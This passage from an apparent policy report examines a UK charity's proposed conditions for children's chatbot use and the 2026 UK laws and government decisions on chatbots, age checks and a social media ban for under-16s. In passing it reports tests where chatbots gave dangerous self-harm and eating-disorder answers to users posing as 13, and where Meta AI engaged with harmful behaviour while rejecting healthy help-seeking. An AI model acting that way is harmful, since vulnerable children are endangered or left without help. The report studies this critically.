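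CCDH's test casts doubt on that interpretation. Its researchers had linked their accounts at least a day in advance, and the British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions on suicide and self-harm, so a long history is evidently not necessary. But the American and Canadian parents received no warning, which OpenAI's three-hour rule cannot explain, and no parent received one about the questions on eating disorders.

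The charity asks for strict referral criteria without saying who should receive the referral. A parent is the obvious choice for many children, but telling a parent would be dangerous for a child who is being abused at home. Any referral scheme also depends on knowing which users are under 16. OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate a user's age from how they use it, but the accounts that Common Sense Media registered as adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

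### Refusals and the therapeutic exemption

The charity also wants to restrict what chatbots can say about mental health, self-harm and suicidal thoughts, with an exemption for "clearly defined therapeutic use cases". This would reduce dangerous answers like those CCDH collected. But a child in distress may have chosen the chatbot because they could not face telling a person. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it, so a parent or teacher might not know that a child had asked for help and been refused.

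A badly designed restriction can also do harm. Common Sense Media's assessment of Meta AI found that the assistant engaged with harmful behaviour but rejected healthy attempts to seek help. The charity opposes a social media ban for under-16s partly because losing imperfect peer support could push some suicidal young people towards far more dangerous forums. The same could happen to a child whose chatbot will not discuss how they feel, but the charity does not address this possibility.

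Under the charity's proposal, a bot that declines to act as a counsellor could still respond kindly, ask about immediate danger and direct the child to a helpline or a trusted adult. Common Sense Media recommends much the same, a rapid handoff to human care. The charity would do well to include this minimum response in its conditions, because a company could otherwise comply by blocking the subject.

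The exemption also needs a definition that tests whether a product is safe, because a therapy label doesn't show that it is. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that apps built for therapy were frequently no safer than general chatbots, and rated the popular app Wysa an unacceptable risk. Apps that involved licensed professionals were safer. This suggests that one test for the exemption could be whether clinicians are involved, though involving them would make the services more expensive to run.

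### Records that vanish

The last condition is that companies keep children's conversations and make them available for safety and investigatory purposes. The charity objects to Meta's "Incognito mode" on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, which it says will prevent Meta, the police and coroners from seeing a child's AI conversations after a death. It cites no study on this point, but the inquest into Molly Russell's death depended on records from technology companies. Missing records harm children indirectly, by making it harder to find out what happened and to protect other children.

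Keeping records puts privacy at risk, as Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown. The planned sale excludes under-18s' data, but the American states told the court that the company had lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. Brinsa infers that much of the children's data is probably stored under adult accounts. The charity does not say how long companies should keep records or who could read them without a court order. A short retention period, with a duty to preserve the records when a child dies or comes to serious harm, would achieve most of what the charity wants with less risk to privacy.

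### From the evidence to harm in children

The charity has much better evidence of its own on social media. In 2025 it set up a test account for a fictional 15-year-old girl and engaged briefly with popular posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. Afterwards, 97% of the videos that Instagram Reels recommended and 96% of those on TikTok's For You page were potentially harmful. The charity also surveyed 1,897 children aged 13 to 17, and 37% said they had seen potentially harmful content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week.

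The charity had neither for chatbots in May 2026, and it does not appear to have published a chatbot test since. The only original figure on chatbots in its consultation response is from a poll in which 85% of adults were concerned about chatbots giving children harmful or inappropriate mental health advice. The poll shows that action would be popular, but it is not evidence that such advice is common or has hurt anyone, particularly as adults may have formed their opinions from news reports about the same few cases.

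The tests by CCDH and Common Sense Media show that a product millions of children use can give dangerous answers to a user who says they are 13. They cannot show how many real children ask such questions or what those children do next. Tests that start a new conversation for each question are also not suited to detecting dependence that grows slowly. Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), considers risks of this kind, which develop over time without any single harmful message, according to Children of the Digital Age. Individual deaths, such as Sewell Setzer's, show how a vulnerable person's conversations with a chatbot can go badly wrong, but they usually do not establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

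The evidence lacks a study that follows children over time and compares heavy chatbot users with similar children who are not. Companies hold the records that would make such a study easiest. Ofcom is researching chatbot services, according to its *Transparency notice* (2026), and can demand information that charities cannot.

The charity responds that incomplete evidence about how online services cause harm "should not be a barrier to action". This is persuasive for safety testing, because the company that profits from a product is best placed to show that it is safe, and the tests of ChatGPT are good reason to ask it to do so. The argument is less persuasive for the restrictions on sensitive topics, which could leave some children worse off. Nobody has yet compared these restrictions with a chatbot that responds carefully and refers the child to a person.

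## How UK law on chatbots changed in 2026

In 2026 Parliament gave ministers two powers that they could use to regulate chatbots, one concerning illegal content and the other children's access to online services. The Molly Rose Foundation had wanted action on both, but it also wanted a new Online Safety Act, which the government has not promised.

### The February announcement

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set out the plan on 16 February, a month after Ofcom opened its investigation into X over Grok. The UK government's *PM: “No platform gets a free pass”* (2026) promised to make every chatbot provider meet the illegal content duties in the Online Safety Act. Ministers would also take a power to act "within months" on a forthcoming consultation about children's lives online, without needing a new Act each time technology changed. Another measure would preserve data after a child's death,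 unless the child's online activity was clearly irrelevant.

Andy Burrows, the charity's chief executive, said the announcement should reassure parents and could soon bring action against "high-risk AI Chatbots". But he called it a "downpayment" and asked Starmer to commit to a new Online Safety Act that would make product safety and children's wellbeing "the cost of doing business in the UK". The NSPCC also supported the plan and said such measures, if introduced quickly, would protect children far better than a blanket social media ban.

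### A new crime or a new power

Ministers put the first power into the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says they did so because of the Online Safety Act's "uneven application" to generative AI.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's rights online, wanted to make it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot. On 18 March, the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). RPC thought companies could then be responsible for illegal and harmful uses of their products in private.

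The best argument for the offence is that the Online Safety Act is weakest on private conversation. An offence of supply concerns the product, so prosecutors might not need to find a person who intended a particular reply. It would also put the rule in the Act itself, whereas a power has no effect on companies until a minister uses it. The threat of prosecution would give companies a strong reason to test their chatbots. RPC advised developers to check their training material and "vigorously stress test" their safeguards even though the offence was only a proposal.

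Ministers also had a good argument for regulation over a criminal offence. A language model can give a forbidden answer despite serious precautions, especially to a user who keeps trying, and a criminal offence has to define when the company is guilty. A regulator can require reasonable precautions and revise them as products change. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes that ministers could extend the existing duties of user-to-user and search services to AI providers, so Ofcom would not have to run a separate system. Parliament could have combined a narrow offence for reckless suppliers with regulation for everyone else.

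The ministers' power became law, but lawyers disagree about whether the offence did. Wiggin, another law firm, writes that the Act makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Osborne Clarke lists no such offence. In June, six weeks after the Act passed, RPC described it as a proposal and saw no immediate risk for developers. The general offence therefore probably did not become law. However, the Act created narrower offences of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people.

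### What the Crime and Policing Act allows

The Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act both became law on 29 April. The Crime and Policing Act adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, allowing ministers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which receives less parliamentary scrutiny than a new Act. They can do so to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes that the Online Safety Act singles out. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* says that the power covers any internet service that can produce AI content, and that companies could face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. A companion app with no search or sharing features could therefore come under the Online Safety Act for the first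 time.

The power does not cover content that is dangerous but legal. Stephenson Harwood gives the example of chatbot replies that encourage self-harm or suicide. If ministers only applied the existing illegal content duties to companion apps, the problem of intent would still leave out many of the replies that most worry a suicide-prevention charity.

Ministers may be able to fix part of this problem. Yan reported that the amendment that created the power let them alter any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. They could use it to write duties for private conversations, which would partly answer Rei-Anderson's doubt that rules about the spread of content can work for chatbots. But it also lets them rewrite much of the Act by regulations, which Parliament can normally only accept or reject as a whole.

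### What the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act allows

The second power suits the charity's proposals better because ministers can use it even where nothing illegal is involved. Section 70 of the *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) lets them make regulations to protect children from "a risk of harm". The regulations can require a company to keep children below a chosen age off a service or away from particular features. They can also limit how long and at what times of day children use a service.

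The charity's conditional ban on chatbots for under-16s appears to fit within this power. Regulations can bar children from a type of service, make exceptions, and refer to published standards that a service must meet. Ministers could therefore bar under-16s from chatbots in general but exempt any chatbot that meets a safety standard.

The power is also limited to controlling what children can use, so it is no substitute for a general duty to make products safe. It would not protect adults such as Laura Reiley's daughter. The Act says ministers "must" use the power after the consultation but lets them decide which rules are appropriate, so they could meet that duty without regulating chatbots at all.

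### The decisions of June and July

The consultation ran from 2 March to 26 May and drew 116,211 responses, including more than 54,000 from parents and 14,000 from children. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced the main decisions on 15 June in the government's *Growing up in the online world: progress statement* (2026). The best-known decision was to ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s.

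For chatbots, the government chose a narrower restriction. Services whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships would be closed to under-18s. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT would stay open to all ages, but users would have to prove they were adults before using sexually explicit features. The statement describes "romantic companion apps" as designed for adults, but the ban on under-18s would apply only to services with a mainly sexual purpose, so it would not cover a companion app that acts as a child's devoted friend without sexual content.

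This focus on sex leaves out much of what people told the government. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not measure national opinion, but they show that the concern extended beyond campaigners. In the government's defence, sexual role-play is easier to define than unhealthy friendship, and the rule covers explicit features on general-purpose chatbots as well as specialist apps. The rule makes sense as a first step, but it does not address dependence or bad advice about suicide.

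The government's *Growing up in the online world: government response* (2026), published in July, partly addressed both. Chatbots, except those typically used in business or customer service, will have to impose regular breaks on all under-18s. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will help decide how long and how frequent these should be. Ministers hope the breaks will guard against emotional attachment while letting children keep the benefits of AI.

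The response cites no study showing that breaks from chatbots achieve this. The government had run a four-week pilot with about 300 teenagers, but it tested limits on social media. A break does not change what the chatbot says before or after it, and a badly timed one could cut off a child who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. The regulations should at least require the chatbot to direct such a child to help before the break starts.

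The government promised to work with regulators on harmful mental health advice from chatbots and said it might ban children from certain chatbots if other measures failed. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, can already act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. But many teenagers seek advice from general assistants that make no such claim.

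The July response also said that the Online Safety Act already covered most of the chatbots children use most. The Act does cover these services, but the claim makes children sound better protected than they are, because the children's safety duties exclude many private chatbot replies.

The table compares the government's measures with the charity's conditions.

| The charity's condition | The government's position by July 2026 |
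|---|---|
| No chatbots for under-16s unless they meet the conditions | General chatbots open to all ages; sexual companion services closed to under-18s |
| No human-like features, and limits on imitating friendship | Risk acknowledged, but no restriction beyond breaks |
| No features designed to prolong use | Mandatory breaks for under-18s, with details undecided |
| Safety tests, safeguarding checks and referral to help | No specific requirement |
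| Limits on mental health conversations, with a therapeutic exemption | Action promised with regulators; bans on some services possible |
| Children's conversations kept for investigators | A February promise to preserve data after a child's death, described as social media data |

The government has responded to most of the charity's concerns, but usually with a weaker measure or a promise to decide later. The largest gap is in safety testing. In June ministers said companies were responsible for making products safe for children, but they did not require chatbot companies to prove that their products were safe.

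### The objection to age checks

Any rule that treats children differently requires companies to know who is a child. Paige Collings and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, oppose the social media ban partly for this reason. In a July article for the technology site Techdirt, they argue that the ban burdens users of all ages and that no method of checking everyone's age is both reliable and protective of privacy (Collings and York, 2026). They add that young people will lose educational videos and contact with distant friends and family.

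The government replies that many adults will not need a new check. *Fact sheet* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), says that a platform could rely on an account more than 16 years old or a linked credit card. Kendall also asked Ofcom to prioritise privacy and data security when assessing age-check methods. In the consultation, 63% of respondents to the full version agreed that adults should complete age checks more often if this made children safer. That shows some willingness to accept more frequent checks, but it does not address whether the checks are reliable. The July response itself cites an Internet Matters finding that 32% of children had bypassed an age check, most often by entering a false date of birth.

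How much privacy chatbot users would lose depends on which measure the government adopts. The June rule would affect only people who want sexual features. Mandatory breaks would affect far more, because a company would have to either identify its under-18 users or interrupt everybody. The response's section on chatbots does not explain how companies should do this. The charity's conditional ban raises the same problem, because a company whose general assistant failed the conditions would have to check the age of every user, including adults who ask only for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

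### Why the charity supports one ban and not the other

The charity opposed a blanket social media ban for under-16s but asked for a conditional ban on chatbots. The main difference is that a social media ban would take away a place where children talk to friends and to people with similar problems. The charity's warning about more dangerous forums concerns the loss of that support. A chatbot ban would not separate children from friends, because no other person takes part in the conversation.

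A conditional ban also gives companies a reason to remove the dangerous features, because doing so would let them keep their young users. A fixed age limit, by contrast, leaves the product unchanged for everyone who has just turned 16. The charity's position is therefore more consistent than it first looks. It is weakest for children who confide only in a chatbot, since the same warning applies to them.

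The government's social media ban has since turned out to be partly conditional. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) reports that a platform can avoid the ban by dropping the features that bring it within the rules, for example by replacing an endless feed with a simple one. The government's plan for livestreaming and contact with strangers is even closer to the charity's model. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), both will be restricted for under-16s on all services that offer them unless companies satisfy the government that these features can be managed safely. The charity wants the same burden of proof for chatbots. Ministers have not explained why a company should have to show that livestreaming is safe for a 14-year-old but not that an artificial companion is.

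### The new Act the charity wants

The charity sees all these measures as temporary. It wants a new Online Safety Act with an overall duty of care, which would make companies responsible for protecting users from foreseeable harm rather than only for completing listed tasks. It also wants companies to test products before release.

Another demand is to end the "safe harbour" in the current Act. Under this provision, a company that follows the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met the corresponding duties, even if it knows of a danger the codes do not address. For example, a company could closely follow codes written for other services and still offer a chatbot that handles a suicidal child badly.

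The safe harbour lets companies know what they must do, which matters most to small ones without large legal teams, and it helps Ofcom prove clear breaches. A general duty of care would cover new products sooner, but companies and Ofcom would argue about what it required. One compromise would keep the protection for risks that a code covers and remove it where a company has found a serious danger outside the code in its own tests.

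The government has not ruled this out. The June statement acknowledged that some groups wanted "risk-based duties on AI chatbots" and more safety by design, and said ministers would return to such concerns. Ministers have also shown that they will propose a new Act on a single issue. On 8 September Lisa Nandy, who had taken over responsibility for online safety, promised legislation to make major technology companies build protections for children into devices. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records her saying that proposals from Apple and Google to stop children sharing nude images did not "meet the scale of this crisis". She said she would reconsider the need for legislation if the companies solved the problem first.

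### The position in December 2026

Andy Burnham's government, which succeeded Starmer's, has kept the social media ban. On 7 December it announced it would lay the first regulations before Parliament the next day, to take effect on 26 May 2027. It expects them to cover YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and seven other platforms, and Ofcom will publish the final list in May. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

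The opposition parties want stronger measures. Self quotes Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, who welcomed the ban but said that "naming platforms is not enough" without action on addictive design. Anna Sabine of the Liberal Democrats called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and warned that children could move to smaller and more harmful platforms. Children could also move to companion chatbots, which the ban does not restrict unless they share the features of social media.

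The new government also appears to have kept the chatbot measures. The fact sheet, which Nandy's department updated in September, still has sections on chatbot harms and on how mandatory breaks will work. But the regulations laid in December concern social media. The DCMS announcement lists further regulations due by May 2027 on strangers and livestreaming, protections for 16- and 17-year-olds, and attempts to get around the ban, but none on chatbots.

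The July response allowed a year for further regulations, so this does not yet break a promise. But the deadline in the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* applies only to the first regulations made under its power, and the social media rules meet it. The Act therefore sets no deadline for ministers to introduce breaks or any other chatbot measure.

Ofcom will also need the capacity to enforce whatever rules follow. By June it had opened more than 100 online safety investigations and issued over £4 million in fines, according to the progress statement. It will receive an extra £20 million next year, funded by industry fees, but the social media ban will take up some of that.

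The illegal content power has a separate timetable. Ministers must report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards regulations under the Crime and Policing Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The regulations themselves can come later.
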